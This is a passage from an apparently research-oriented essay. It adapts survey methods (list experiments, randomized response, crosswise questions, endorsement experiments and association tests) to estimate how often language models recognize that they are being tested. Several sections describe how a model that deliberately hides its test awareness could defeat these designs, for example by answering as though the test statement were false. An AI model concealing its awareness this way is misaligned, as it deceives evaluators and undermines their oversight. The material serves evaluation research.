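Chupilkin then asked the models about each statement directly, 100 times as a yes/no question and 100 times on a scale from 0 to 100. On the yes/no question, Sonnet approved of nothing, and Gemini and GPT-5 approved only of mass surveillance. The scale produced somewhat more agreement, but only Gemini's and GPT-5's ratings of mass surveillance were above the midpoint. Chupilkin concludes that the list revealed approval that Sonnet and Gemini hold back when asked outright, and calls these tendencies rather than beliefs. But the paper's abstract reports hidden approval of mass surveillance in all three models,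 although two had approved of it openly.

### Why the list hid nothing

The problem with this reading is that the control items did not hide the models' answers to the sensitive item. Any competent model agrees with exactly two of the control items, so on the long list a count of two means no to the sensitive item and a count of three means yes. Anyone who reads the list can work this out.

The list still passes the usual check, because a count of three is between 1 and *J*, which is four here. But that check assumes the researcher doesn't know how the respondent would answer the control items. Chupilkin mixed true and false statements to avoid floor and ceiling effects. This works, but it also fixes the control count at two, and a respondent is protected only if the researcher doesn't know that count.

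The same point shows up in the statistics. Blair, Coppock and Moor give the variance of a list estimate from *N* respondents, split evenly between the lists, as

*[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)*

Here *V* is the variance of the control count and *C* is its covariance with the sensitive answer. If the control count is always two, *V* and *C* are both zero, leaving only the variance of a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Variation in the control count makes the list experiment noisy, but without it the total would reveal the sensitive answer, just as a direct question does.

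Sonnet and Gemini nevertheless answered differently in the two formats. They may have held back approval when asked directly and failed to notice that the number would reveal it too. Alternatively, training may have taught them not to say "yes" to a question about torture, without affecting numerical replies. The list would then have bypassed a trained habit, which would be interesting for evaluation awareness, but anonymity would not be the reason it worked. The models may also have interpreted the statement differently in each format. "Torture can sometimes be justified" is a weak claim if taken literally, and a model may take it more literally when it appears among statements about dolphins and the solar system.

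The models may also have miscounted. The placebo result makes it unlikely that they report a higher number just because the list is longer. It doesn't show that they count correctly when a statement is debatable, since rejecting the claim that the Sun rises in the west takes no judgment. A harder check would use a statement that is debatable but not sensitive, such as "Skipping breakfast can sometimes be justified". A model has no obvious reason to hide its view of breakfast, so if the list and the direct question gave different results, the format would be the likely cause. The raw counts would also help identify errors, since every answer to the short list should be two, but Chupilkin reports only the differences between averages.

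GPT-5 may be consistent because it normally reasons before it answers, unlike Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that goes through the statements one at a time would probably judge each one as it would if asked directly, whether or not it is hiding anything. Chupilkin doesn't discuss reasoning, so the study can't show whether this explains GPT-5's consistency.

### A proposed list for evaluation awareness

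The following design, which is only a proposal, would estimate how often a model takes a conversation for a test.

1. Give the model the test prompt and let it finish its work, so that the list cannot affect the behavior that the test measures.
2. For each rollout, have a program choose at random between a list with the sensitive item and a list without it.
3. Send the chosen list as a new message, with the statements in random order. Ask how many are true of the conversation so far, and ask for a single number.
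4. Subtract the average count without the sensitive item from the average count with it.
5. Do the same with comparable real conversations, to learn how often the model takes ordinary use for a test.

The long list might look like this:

- The task was harder than it first appeared.
- The task was easier than it first appeared.
- A second attempt would produce a better result.
- Most people would enjoy this task.
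- This conversation is a test.

The two statements about difficulty can't both be true, which keeps the count below the maximum. The statement about a second attempt should often be true, and the one about enjoyment less often. A pilot study would have to confirm these expectations for each model and type of task. The short list would replace the sensitive item with a placebo, such as "This conversation is in Latin". In a coding session, a model might take "test" to mean a software test, so "a test of an AI model" may be safer wording.

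These control items are vaguer than Blair and Imai would like. An item that can be checked against the transcript, such as whether the user's first message contains a question mark, would be clearer but wouldn't hide the model's answer about the test. The tester could look up the control answers and subtract them from the count, whereas an interviewer can't look up whether gasoline taxes upset someone. The tester therefore has to use items that call for judgment and accept less reliable answers. Even then, the model might not treat its answer as private.

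Some matters of judgment would make poor control items because the sensitive item could change the model's answers to them, which is called a design effect. For example, "The user is new to this subject" means something different after a statement suggesting that the user may be a test script.

The tester should also include some rollouts in which the prompt states that the conversation is a test. The model then knows the answer and has little reason to hide it, so the estimate should be close to 100%. If the estimate were 80%, the method would be missing a fifth of the cases for reasons other than concealment, most likely miscounting.

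### How many rollouts it takes

Suppose that the average count is 2.10 without the sensitive item and 2.45 with it. The estimate is then 35%. If there are 400 rollouts in each arm (the group of rollouts that gets the same list) and the counts have a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.7²/400 + 0.7²/400) ≈ 0.097*

or 9.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 45%. If the tester had asked all 800 rollouts directly and 35% had said yes, the margin would have been about 3.3 points. The list would need about 6,900 rollouts to match that. Blair and Imai found an even larger gap in the 1991 survey, where the standard error was 0.050 for the list and would have been 0.007 for a direct question with the same estimate.

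The tester wants to know whether the list experiment detects more recognition than a direct question does. With 800 rollouts for each method, the two estimates would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If the model answered yes to the direct question in 20% of rollouts, a list estimate of 35% would suggest that the direct question misses some recognition, but with a list estimate of 25%, the difference could easily be due to chance.

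Extra rollouts cost little when the prompt is short, but some tests run for hours. For those, a tester could save money by copying a finished transcript and asking the list question in each copy. The tester could even give both lists to copies of the same transcript, an extreme version of the matched pairs that Blair and Imai recommend for making list experiments more precise. But the copies share whatever happened in the original, so 100 copies of one transcript are not 100 separate rollouts. Copying also removes the anonymity that the list should provide, because with enough copies the tester could work out the answer for a single transcript.

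### When the respondents are rollouts of one model

In a survey of people, an estimate of 35% means that the sensitive item is true for about a third of the population. If the estimate comes from 800 rollouts of one model on one prompt, it means the model has about a 35% chance of counting the sensitive item as true after that prompt. That chance also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's responses, nearly all rollouts would be the same, so the rate would be close to either 0% or 100%.

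More rollouts make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but they provide no information about other prompts, so Chupilkin presents the results as specific to one prompt template. More rollouts also can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, such as reading "test" as "software test". *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), which analyzes what a researcher can learn by asking one model the same yes/no question repeatedly, warns that the answers may share systematic errors. It concludes that a count of such answers is useful only as far as the researcher can calibrate it.

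A tester who wants to describe a whole test suite, or tests in general, needs many prompts and has to allow for differences between them. Suppose that the true recognition rate varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 400 rollouts per arm spread evenly over *P* prompts, and both lists used on every prompt, the variance of the estimate is roughly

*2 × 0.7²/400 + 0.3²/P*

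The number of prompts then matters a great deal, although the total number of rollouts stays the same.

| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt in each arm | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | about 21 points |
| 40 | 10 | about 13 points |
| 400 | 1 | about 10 points |

A tester who treated all 800 rollouts as independent would report a margin of error of 9.7 points in every row. To get the right margin, the tester can compute the difference between the two arms separately for each prompt and base the standard error on how much those differences vary across prompts. This is called clustering the errors by prompt.

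An average of about a third over prompts could also mean either that the model recognizes every prompt as a test about a third of the time, or that it always recognizes a third of the prompts and never the rest. In the second case, the tester could repair or drop the obvious prompts. Telling the cases apart requires a usable estimate for each prompt, which takes hundreds of rollouts per prompt with a list experiment. A tester who wants to make a general claim should therefore use many prompts, while one who wants to improve individual tests should run more rollouts on each.

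### Models that miscount

A model should be able to do a plain count of five statements correctly. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan had 126 model variants count repeated symbols such as the letter "a". The models counted exactly up to some limit and then failed abruptly. Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, made its first error at 27 items.

A list experiment asks the model to judge statements while it counts them. When Dai and Fan gave GPT-5.4 mini a reasoning or coding problem to solve while it counted, it made more counting errors. Their sequences had 32 to 96 items, so the effect may be much smaller for a list of five.

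Counting accuracy can also depend on what the items are. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) introduces WhatCounts, a benchmark in which models count cities, chemicals, people's names, addresses, phone numbers or emojis. All the items on a list belong to the same category and should be counted, so the model doesn't have to judge which ones qualify. OpenAI's o3 was still about 41 percentage points more accurate on its best category than on its worst. The difference was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Marking the start and end of each item did not remove the differences, and greater reasoning effort tended to widen o3's.

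The shortest lists in WhatCounts had 7 to 17 items, so the benchmark doesn't show that models miscount five statements. But it suggests that the content of a list can affect the count, and the lists in the two arms differ in content. If content does affect the count here, Ahlquist's reassurance about equal errors no longer applies. For example, if the words "this conversation is a test" led the model to overlook one other true statement in 5% of rollouts, the estimate would be 5 points too low. Adding a placebo to the short list can't prevent this, because it only makes the lists equally long.

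A tester can use lists of plain facts to measure whether the subject of testing disturbs the model's count. Half the lists would include a true statement about testing, such as "Companies test AI models before release", and the other half would include a true statement about something else. The tester knows the correct count for every list and can compare the model's accuracy on the two halves.

### Reasoning that goes through the list

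If a model that writes out its reasoning is asked how many of five statements are true, it will probably judge them one at a time, noting that the task was harder than it looked and that the conversation seems to be a test, and then add up the total. The tester can then read the sensitive answer directly. If the model writes that answer down, a direct question would have worked as well, with a much smaller margin of error. A model that hides its recognition has no more reason to reveal it in this reasoning than in any other.

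The tester could switch reasoning off for the list question, if the model allows it, and ask for the number immediately. That restores whatever cover the control items provide, but the model then has to judge five statements and count the ones that apply without writing anything down. This makes the checks with known answers more important, and the tester should run them with the same settings. Leaving reasoning on but not reading it is a weaker solution, because the model may still write as if others can read it.

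Visible reasoning does have one advantage over a survey of people, where researchers have only the totals and must infer a design effect from odd patterns in them. When a model goes through the list in its reasoning, the tester can compare its verdicts on each control item in the two arms and see which changed when the sensitive item was present. The tester can also compare the verdicts with the final number. If the model marks two statements as true in its reasoning but answers "3", it has either miscounted or counted a statement it had rejected. One mismatch could easily be a slip, but if mismatches were common with the sensitive item and rare with a placebo, the tester would have a reason to suspect that the written reasoning is incomplete.

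## Randomized response, and whether a model can have privacy from its examiner

Randomized response uses chance to hide the respondent's answer, whereas a list experiment uses control items. The respondent uses a private device, such as a die or a spinner, to decide how to answer, so one answer proves little. The researcher knows the device's odds and can work out the rate for the whole group.

A person can roll a die where the interviewer can't see it, but a tester often controls the software a model runs on. It therefore isn't obvious what could serve as the die, or what the model would gain from hiding the result. No published study appears to have used randomized response to test for evaluation awareness.

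### A spinner, a die and a mother's birthday

Warner introduced the method in 1965 in *Randomized Response*, reasoning that people would cooperate more readily if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. In Warner's design, everyone belongs either to Group A, which has the sensitive trait, or to Group B, which doesn't. Respondents spin a spinner that points to A with a known probability and otherwise to B, and then say only whether it pointed to their own group. A "yes" can therefore come from a member of either group.

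The forced-response version is easier to explain. Cerri, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A fine balance*, illustrate it with a question about fishing without a permit. The respondent rolls a die. One number means "say yes", another means "say no", and the other four mean "answer truthfully". The weakness is that "no" always looks safer. Vosgerau (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, reports that people worry that others will take an innocent "yes" for an admission. If enough of them refuse to give the forced "yes", the estimate can fall below zero.

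The crosswise model replaces the randomizing device with a second question. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) uses an example from a study of corruption in Costa Rica. Respondents read two statements, one about being willing to bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket, the other about having a mother born in October, November or December. They say whether their answers to the two are the same (both true or both false) or different. The researcher knows how common such birthdays are, but not when this respondent's mother was born. Neither answer looks like a denial, so respondents have no obviously safe choice.

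### From the share of "same" answers to a rate

Let *π* be the share of respondents with the sensitive trait, *p* the known share with the unrelated trait, and *L* the share who answer "same". If the two traits are independent, a respondent has both with probability *πp* and neither with probability (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*). Therefore

*L = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)*

and solving for *π* gives the estimate

*π̂ = (L + p − 1) / (2p − 1)*

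If *p* is 0.25 and 57.5% of respondents answer "same", the estimate is (0.575 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1), or 35%. The same formula applies to Warner's spinner, where *p* is the chance that it points to A and *L* is the share of "yes" answers.

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) gives a general formula that also covers the die. If people with the trait say "yes" with probability *q₁* and people without it with probability *q₀*, the estimated share of people with the trait is (share of "yes" answers − *q₀*) / (*q₁* − *q₀*). For the die, *q₁* is 5/6 and *q₀* is 1/6.

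A single answer still reveals something about the respondent. In the example, a respondent who answers "different" has about a 62% chance of having the trait, and one who answers "same" has about a 15% chance. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of respondent as from the other. Han and Hashimoto call a guaranteed limit of this sort local differential privacy. Moving *p* closer to one half lowers the limit but makes the estimate noisier, and at exactly one half the answers carry no information. In Warner's words, "the burden of cooperating passes from the interviewee to the interviewer", who has to collect a larger sample.

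With *n* respondents, the 95% margin of error is

*1.96 × √(L(1 − L)/n) / |2p − 1|*

For 800 rollouts and the numbers above, the margin of error is about 6.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a direct question and 9.7 for the list experiment in the previous section. The crosswise model is more precise than the list experiment partly because every respondent gets the sensitive question, while only half do in a list experiment.

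The extra noise can be worth accepting. Warner considers a sample of 1,000 in which 60% have the trait and a tenth of those deny it when asked directly, which makes the direct estimate 6 points too low. Using a spinner with *p* = 0.7 instead gives an estimate with less than half the mean squared error (a measure that combines bias and noise), if everyone follows the instructions.

### What careless answers do to the estimate

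Respondents who misunderstand or ignore the instructions in effect answer at random. They say "same" half the time, and putting *L* = 0.5 into the formula gives an estimate of 50% whatever *p* is. Random answers cause the same distortion as in a list experiment without a placebo. If a share *u* of answers is random, the expected estimate is again (1 − *u*) × *π* + 0.5 × *u*. With a true rate of 2% and 15% of answers random, the estimate is 9.2%, more than four times the true rate.

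| True rate | 5% of answers random | 15% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 16.4% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| 35% | 35.8% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 78.5% | 75.5% | 71.0% |

The range is realistic for people. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that between 12% and 30% of respondents answer crosswise questions at random. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, got crosswise estimates as high as 15% for traits that almost nobody has.

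Atsusaka and Stevenson's remedy is an anchor question, a second crosswise question whose sensitive statement has a known rate. A tester could use "This conversation is in Latin", which is false in an English conversation. With *p* at 0.25, a model that never answered at random would answer "same" 75% of the time, and each percentage point of random answers would lower that share by a quarter of a point. If the model answered "same" 71.25% of the time, *u* would be 15%, and the tester could correct the 9.2% back to 2%. The correction assumes that the model is equally careless on both questions. It also takes a lot of data, because with 800 rollouts the 15% estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

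A model's mistakes may favor one answer. Suppose that in 10% of rollouts it says "same" regardless of the statements, perhaps because that word comes first. Those answers alone would give an estimate of −50%, so they lower the overall estimate by at least 5 points. Wolter and Diekmann randomized the order of the two answers, and gave half of their crosswise respondents unrelated questions with a low rate and the other half questions with a high rate. The same precautions would help with a model. If *p* is 0.25 in half of the rollouts and 0.75 in the other half, the estimates from a fixed preference for "same" average 50%, as they do for random answers, so the tester can correct for both in the same way.

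### Where a model's coin would come from

Every version of randomized response that uses a device assumes that the interviewer can't see the outcome, as Cerri and colleagues note, for instance because a cup covers the die. The crosswise model instead relies on a personal fact that the interviewer doesn't know, such as the respondent's mother's birthday. A language model has no personal history of this kind, so its randomness would have to come from somewhere else.

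**Sampling.** A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. To follow the forced-response rules without a separate randomizing device, the model would have to give "yes" a probability of 5/6 if it recognized the test and 1/6 if it didn't.

Chat models are poor at randomizing their answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. GPT-4o is an old model, but five other model families also favored particular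 numbers. Training a model to follow instructions seems to worsen the problem. In every family where Jang and colleagues could compare versions with and without this training, the version with it strayed further from the requested odds.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models to output a 1 with a stated probability, and tested 101 different probabilities. The models missed the target by about 20 percentage points on average. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, but rewording the request halved Llama 3.1's error. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models' simulated coin flips are nearly fair when prompted in one language but badly skewed in another.

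An error of that size ruins the estimate. If the tester assumes a *p* of 0.25 but the model's coin has a *p* of 0.45, a true rate of 2% would appear as about 40%. The tester can measure the coin by having the model toss it openly in separate rollouts, much as Wolter and Diekmann asked a separate group their unrelated questions directly. However, the coin might behave differently when the answer to a sensitive question depends on it.

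Even a perfect coin of this kind would not keep the model's answer private. Some interfaces show the probabilities of the words a model might have chosen, and Jang and colleagues got their probabilities this way. A tester who sees a probability of 5/6 for "yes" knows the model's answer from one rollout. Without such access, the tester can copy the transcript and ask again from the same point, which an interviewer can't do with a person. In 20 copies, a model that recognized the test would say "yes" about 17 times, and one that didn't would say it about 3 times.

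A model could generate something random in its hidden reasoning and use it to decide how to answer. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) had models write a random string and then calculate a choice from it, for example by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. They scored the results by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the choices match the requested odds exactly. For a coin with odds of 30 to 70, the method lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.117 to 0.010 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.070 to 0.002, which is as good as the score from a real random number generator. Jang and colleagues found that step-by-step procedures didn't help GPT-4o, because the random number it drew for them was itself predictable. This is less of a problem with a long string, because the biases of individual characters largely cancel out.

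The coin problem therefore seems solvable for models that reason, but the privacy problem remains. Anyone who can read the reasoning can see the string, the calculation and probably the true answer. An outside tester may see only a summary, but the developer, whose opinion of the model presumably matters most, can usually read everything.

The model also has to toss the coin and answer in the same turn. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, note that standard chat interfaces discard hidden reasoning between turns, so a model told to think of a number and remember it for the next question has no record of it. They prove that a model that sees only the public conversation can't both keep a secret and answer consistently with it. They also had models host the word game Hangman, copied the conversation partway through and asked about a different candidate word in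 each copy. Standard chat models failed to stick to a single secret word. Giving models a private memory restored consistency, but the tester's own software stores that memory as text.

**A fact in the prompt.** The tester's program could give each rollout a random ticket number and use "My ticket number ends in 1 or 2" as the unrelated statement. Then *p* is exactly 0.2, and the model doesn't have to generate any randomness. In one of Misaki and Akiba's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the requested odds when the prompt included a fresh random string, so models can use randomness supplied in the prompt.

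But the tester wrote the prompt, so they can look up the ticket number and decode every answer, which makes the design equivalent to asking directly. To prevent this, a third party could draw the numbers, pass on only the words "same" and "different", and delete the rest. That would protect those particular rollouts, but the tester could still run the same transcript again with visible numbers. The model also has only the prompt as evidence that any of this is happening.

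### What a model would have to fear

These designs remove a reason for hiding the truth, so they help only if the respondent knows the answer, fears the consequences of disclosing it, and believes the design protects them. Whether a model meets these conditions depends on why it didn't mention the test.

Deliberate concealment is the closest match to the human case, because the model knows the answer and has a reason to hide it. But randomized response would not protect the model from the likely consequences of answering. A drug user fears that the interviewer or the police will identify them, and the die prevents that. A rollout ends with its answer and faces no later penalty. If a developer learns that its model recognizes tests, it may redesign the tests, retrain the model or delay its release, all of which affect the model as a whole. The developer would base these decisions on how often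 the model recognizes tests, which randomized response reveals.

Protection for a single rollout could matter during training, when individual responses are rewarded or penalized. If graders had penalized responses that mentioned a test, the model might have learned that admissions are penalized. It would also have to infer that an ambiguous answer escapes the penalty. Models might also be imitating people. Their training data includes a great deal of text in which people speak more freely when they are anonymous, and models reproduce some human survey biases, as the earlier experiments with personality questionnaires showed. A promise of privacy might then change a model's answer even though the model has nothing to gain from privacy. A tester could check this by making a true promise of privacy in half of the rollouts and none in the other half.

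The model also has to believe that the coin protects it. A capable model may know that testers can read its reasoning, copy its transcript or probe its activations. The better it understands its situation, the less reason it has to trust the coin, and the models that recognize tests most reliably may be the ones that understand their situation best. If a tester falsely promised secrecy, later models might read about the trick, as with the bogus pipeline described earlier.

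If a model avoids mentioning tests only because training taught it to, and not because it fears the consequences, a promise of privacy is irrelevant. Any benefit from randomized response would then have to come from the form of the answer.

Sometimes a model's recognition that it is being evaluated affects what it does without appearing in its reasoning. Privacy doesn't help here either. If the model can report the recognition when asked, a direct question is enough. If it can't, it will guess or say no, whether or not a die roll masks its answer.

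The last possibility is that the model didn't recognize the test. The correct estimate is then zero, but random answers push the crosswise model's estimate above that. If 15% of answers are random, a completely unaware model would appear to recognize 7.5% of tests, and a tester who expects hidden awareness could easily mistake that for evidence of it.

### Hiding the average

Randomized response works for people who don't mind the researcher knowing how common something is, as long as nobody can connect it with them. It wouldn't uncover a rigged election in a village where everyone wants to hide the fraud from outsiders, because the total would reveal the fraud even if each answer were anonymous. The same problem arises with a model disposed to make its examiner underestimate its awareness of being evaluated.

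Such a model could hide its awareness from this design. In the crosswise version, it would answer as though the statement about the test were false, saying "different" when the unrelated statement is true and "same" when it isn't. With *p* at 0.25, it would say "same" 75% of the time, and the estimate would be zero. An unaware model would give the same answers, so no statistical check could tell the two apart. Atsusaka and Stevenson count the lack of a safe option among the advantages of the crosswise model. It keeps individual people from choosing an answer just to look innocent, but it doesn't stop a respondent that follows one policy for all its answers.

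With the die, the model would obey the forced answers and say "no" whenever the die called for the truth, which also gives an estimate of zero. The lying would be detectable only if the model also said "no" when the die required a "yes". Saying "no" every time would produce an impossible estimate of −25%.

Randomized response is therefore weakest in the case that worries testers most, when a model deliberately misleads them about how often it recognizes a test. Testers would learn very little about such a model from an estimate near zero. A high estimate could still be informative if they have ruled out careless answers and a faulty coin.

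### Answers in an unfamiliar form

The best argument for trying these designs anyway is that indirect questions may get around training that suppresses certain responses, which doesn't depend on the model having privacy. A model that has learned not to write "this is a test" may not have learned to avoid the word "different", or a color. Chupilkin expects indirect questions to get around a model's strategic pretense as well, but that is much less plausible.

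There is a little evidence for this. Two of the models in Chupilkin's experiment expressed approval of torture with a number but not with a "yes". The Qwen model that used the section sign kept using it after training made it mention tests less often. But it had learned the sign before that training, so the result doesn't show that a model in the habit of not mentioning tests would still use a code it hadn't been trained to use.

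Cerri and colleagues describe a design from 1990 that would suit this purpose. The respondent gets two decks of cards, one for a true answer of "yes" and one for "no". They draw a card from the deck that matches their answer and report only its color. In a study of bird hunting in China, 80% of the cards in the "yes" deck were red, against 20% in the "no" deck. Respondents were more likely to believe they were anonymous than with the forced-response version. To test a model, a program could draw a card from each deck and put both in the prompt, and the model would name the color of the card that matches its answer. It wouldn't have to toss a coin or combine two statements. It would also never have to say anything false, as it sometimes would when a die determines the answer. A model with strong training in honesty might refuse to give a forced "yes".

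If the unfamiliar format is what makes models report more recognition, though, the tester doesn't need the cards. A coded direct question, such as "Answer *red* if this conversation was a test and *black* if it wasn't", is just as unfamiliar and has the same margin of error as an ordinary direct question. A sensible trial would use the plain question, the coded question and the two decks on separate sets of rollouts, with an anchor question for the decks to correct for careless answers. If models reported recognition more often with the coded question than with the plain one, and no more often with the decks than with the coded question, the unfamiliar format would be the likely reason, and the tester could drop the cards and avoid the noise they add. If only the decks raised the rate, that would be the first real sign that a model responds to privacy.

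## Measures that never ask about evaluation

List experiments and randomized response both show the model a statement such as "this conversation is a test", so either can still produce *r*, the suspicion that a question itself creates. In other designs, psychologists and survey researchers never ask the sensitive question. They ask about something else and infer the hidden attitude from a shift in ratings, from reaction times or from the choice between two statements.

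These designs should create less suspicion, but they require a longer inference. A "yes" to "Was this a test?" is at least about the test, whereas a model's favorite color is informative only if it is linked to testing, and the tester has to demonstrate that link.

### Rating a policy and its backers

In an endorsement experiment, respondents say how much they support a policy. A random half of them also read that a controversial person or group backs it, so nobody has to say what they think of the backer. EGAP gives an example from the 2008 American presidential campaign, in which researchers asked about a proposal to give about 12 million undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship. Some respondents read that Barack Obama backed it, some that John McCain did, and some saw no backer named. The difference in support between the Obama version and the version without a backer measures Democrats'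 bias toward their own party and Republicans' bias against the other party. Researchers have also used the design to study support for militant groups, and have checked it against a real vote in Mississippi.

The estimate is the average rating with the endorsement minus the average rating without it, so it is measured in rating points and isn't the share of respondents who changed their rating. A drop of 0.3 on a five-point scale could mean that 10% of people lowered their rating by three points or that 30% lowered it by one. The endorsement may also change what people think the policy contains, in which case the rating can change for reasons unrelated to how they feel about the backer.

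In a proposed version for models, the tester would ask the model to rate several rules for AI systems, such as one requiring them to log every file they open. In half the rollouts, the prompt would add that a team that tests AI models for dangerous behavior supports the rule. Lower ratings in those rollouts would suggest that the model has an unfavorable attitude toward testers.

An endorsement experiment can show whether a model approves of testers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model took the present conversation for a test, because a model can approve of testers without noticing that it is talking to one. Random assignment makes the problem worse. It makes recognition equally common in both groups before the endorsement appears, so recognition largely cancels out of the difference between them. The endorsement also mentions testing, so the design isn't free of reactivity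 either.

The tester could instead attach the endorsement to the task itself, by stating in half the rollouts that an evaluation team wrote it, and see whether the model's work changes. EGAP warns of pretreatment effects, in which an experiment finds nothing because the respondents already had the information. Similarly, announcing the test should not change the work of a model that had already recognized it. But the announcement should also have no effect on a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, so a null result can't distinguish between the two.

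### Sorting words against the clock

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) uses a sorting task instead of a direct question. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes the usual version, which has seven blocks. Participants first practice sorting faces or names into two groups and words into two categories. Then they do both tasks at once, pressing the same key for a pleasant word as for a White face, and a second key when they see an unpleasant word or a Black face. After more practice, the pairings switch, so that Black faces share a key with pleasant words. If people are slower after the switch, psychologists infer that they associate Black faces with unpleasantness. Researchers usually vary which pairing comes first, because order affects speed.

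The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is attractive because people sorting quickly have little chance to manage the impression they make. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, pooled studies that compared IAT scores with behavior and found that self-reports predicted behavior less well when the topic was socially sensitive. In 32 samples on behavior between Black and White people, the IAT predicted behavior better than self-report did. Each measure also added information that the other lacked. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) report that, in that analysis, racially discriminatory behavior correlated at 0.236 with the IAT and 0.117 with self-report.

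Later estimates are lower. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies covering six kinds of outcome, from policy preferences to brain activity, and found a correlation of 0.148. By 2019 the estimate was 0.097. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a score accounts for, which was about 6% in the 2009 analysis, 2% in 2013 and 1% in 2019. The two sides disagree about whether effects of this size matter in a large society. *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, the critics' reply to Greenwald and colleagues, concludes that IAT scores are not good predictors of discrimination, however the data are coded.

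Some of the weakness may come from unreliable measurement. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in another meta-analysis, note that studies in this field regularly ignored measurement error. Error weakens a correlation by a known formula:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behavior measure)*

If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1. This helps the theory more than it helps anyone using the test, because a person's score is just as noisy whatever explains the weak observed correlation.

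Psychologists also disagree about what the IAT measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a shift from the older view that the test reveals attitudes people won't or can't admit. On the newer view, it reflects which things people have often encountered together, whatever they believe. The newer view seems the natural starting point for language models, which learn from such patterns in text. A link between "multiple choice" and "exam" would then show what the training text contained, not what the model has noticed during the current test.

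### Association tests for language models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the IAT into a prompt. The model gets a shuffled list of words, half from each of two categories, and writes one of two names after each word. With the names Julia and Ben and a list of wedding and office words, the score is

*(share of Julia's words that are wedding words) + (share of Ben's words that are office words) − 1*

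The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 had to label school subjects "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it labeled "girl" were in the humanities or arts, and five of the seven it labeled "boy" were sciences, which gives a score of 0.43.

The test revealed bias where direct questions had shown almost none. On a standard benchmark, GPT-4 had correctly answered 98% of ambiguous questions about social groups by saying there was not enough information to judge. On the word lists, eight older models showed stereotypes on 19 of 21 topics. None of them refused the word task, though they refused some related decision tasks, such as recommending two people for two jobs. This is decent evidence that an indirect format can get around a trained reluctance to answer.

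Bai and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts decisions. When GPT-4 completed the word list and then made a decision in the same prompt, a one-point rise in the score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. However, the decision tasks closely mirrored the word lists, and a model that stayed consistent within one prompt would produce the same link. The researchers caution against equating their test with the human IAT, which relies on reaction times. In their version, the model writes out its pairings, so it could notice what the list is about.

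Lee and Lai looked for a measure closer to reaction time by counting the tokens (short pieces of text) that a model writes while it reasons. They told the model to file men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and then asked it to file a single name. In one example, the model used 64 tokens to file "Steve" under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reversed one. Across ten such tests, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B usually spent more tokens on the reversed pairings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent more on the stereotypical pairings for race and gender, and showed the usual pattern only on three less sensitive topics. Lee and Lai suspect that its safety training made it deliberate over the stereotypes. If so, the token count alone can't show whether a pairing is unfamiliar to the model or the model treats it as objectionable.

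Reasoning can also change the answers. Apsel and Jones ran Bai and colleagues' word lists on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT row compares two different models, but in the Claude row only the reasoning setting changed. Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words with no social meaning, such as "cause," which tends to appear near bad things, and "restore," which tends to appear near good things. Reasoning didn't significantly change how the models paired these words with pleasant and unpleasant ones, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. The most likely explanation, which Apsel and Jones offer cautiously, is that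 reasoning gives a model the chance to apply values that its training emphasized. A model trained not to talk about tests might likewise apply that training to a word list about tests, so a tester should compare results with reasoning on and off.

### A word list about testing

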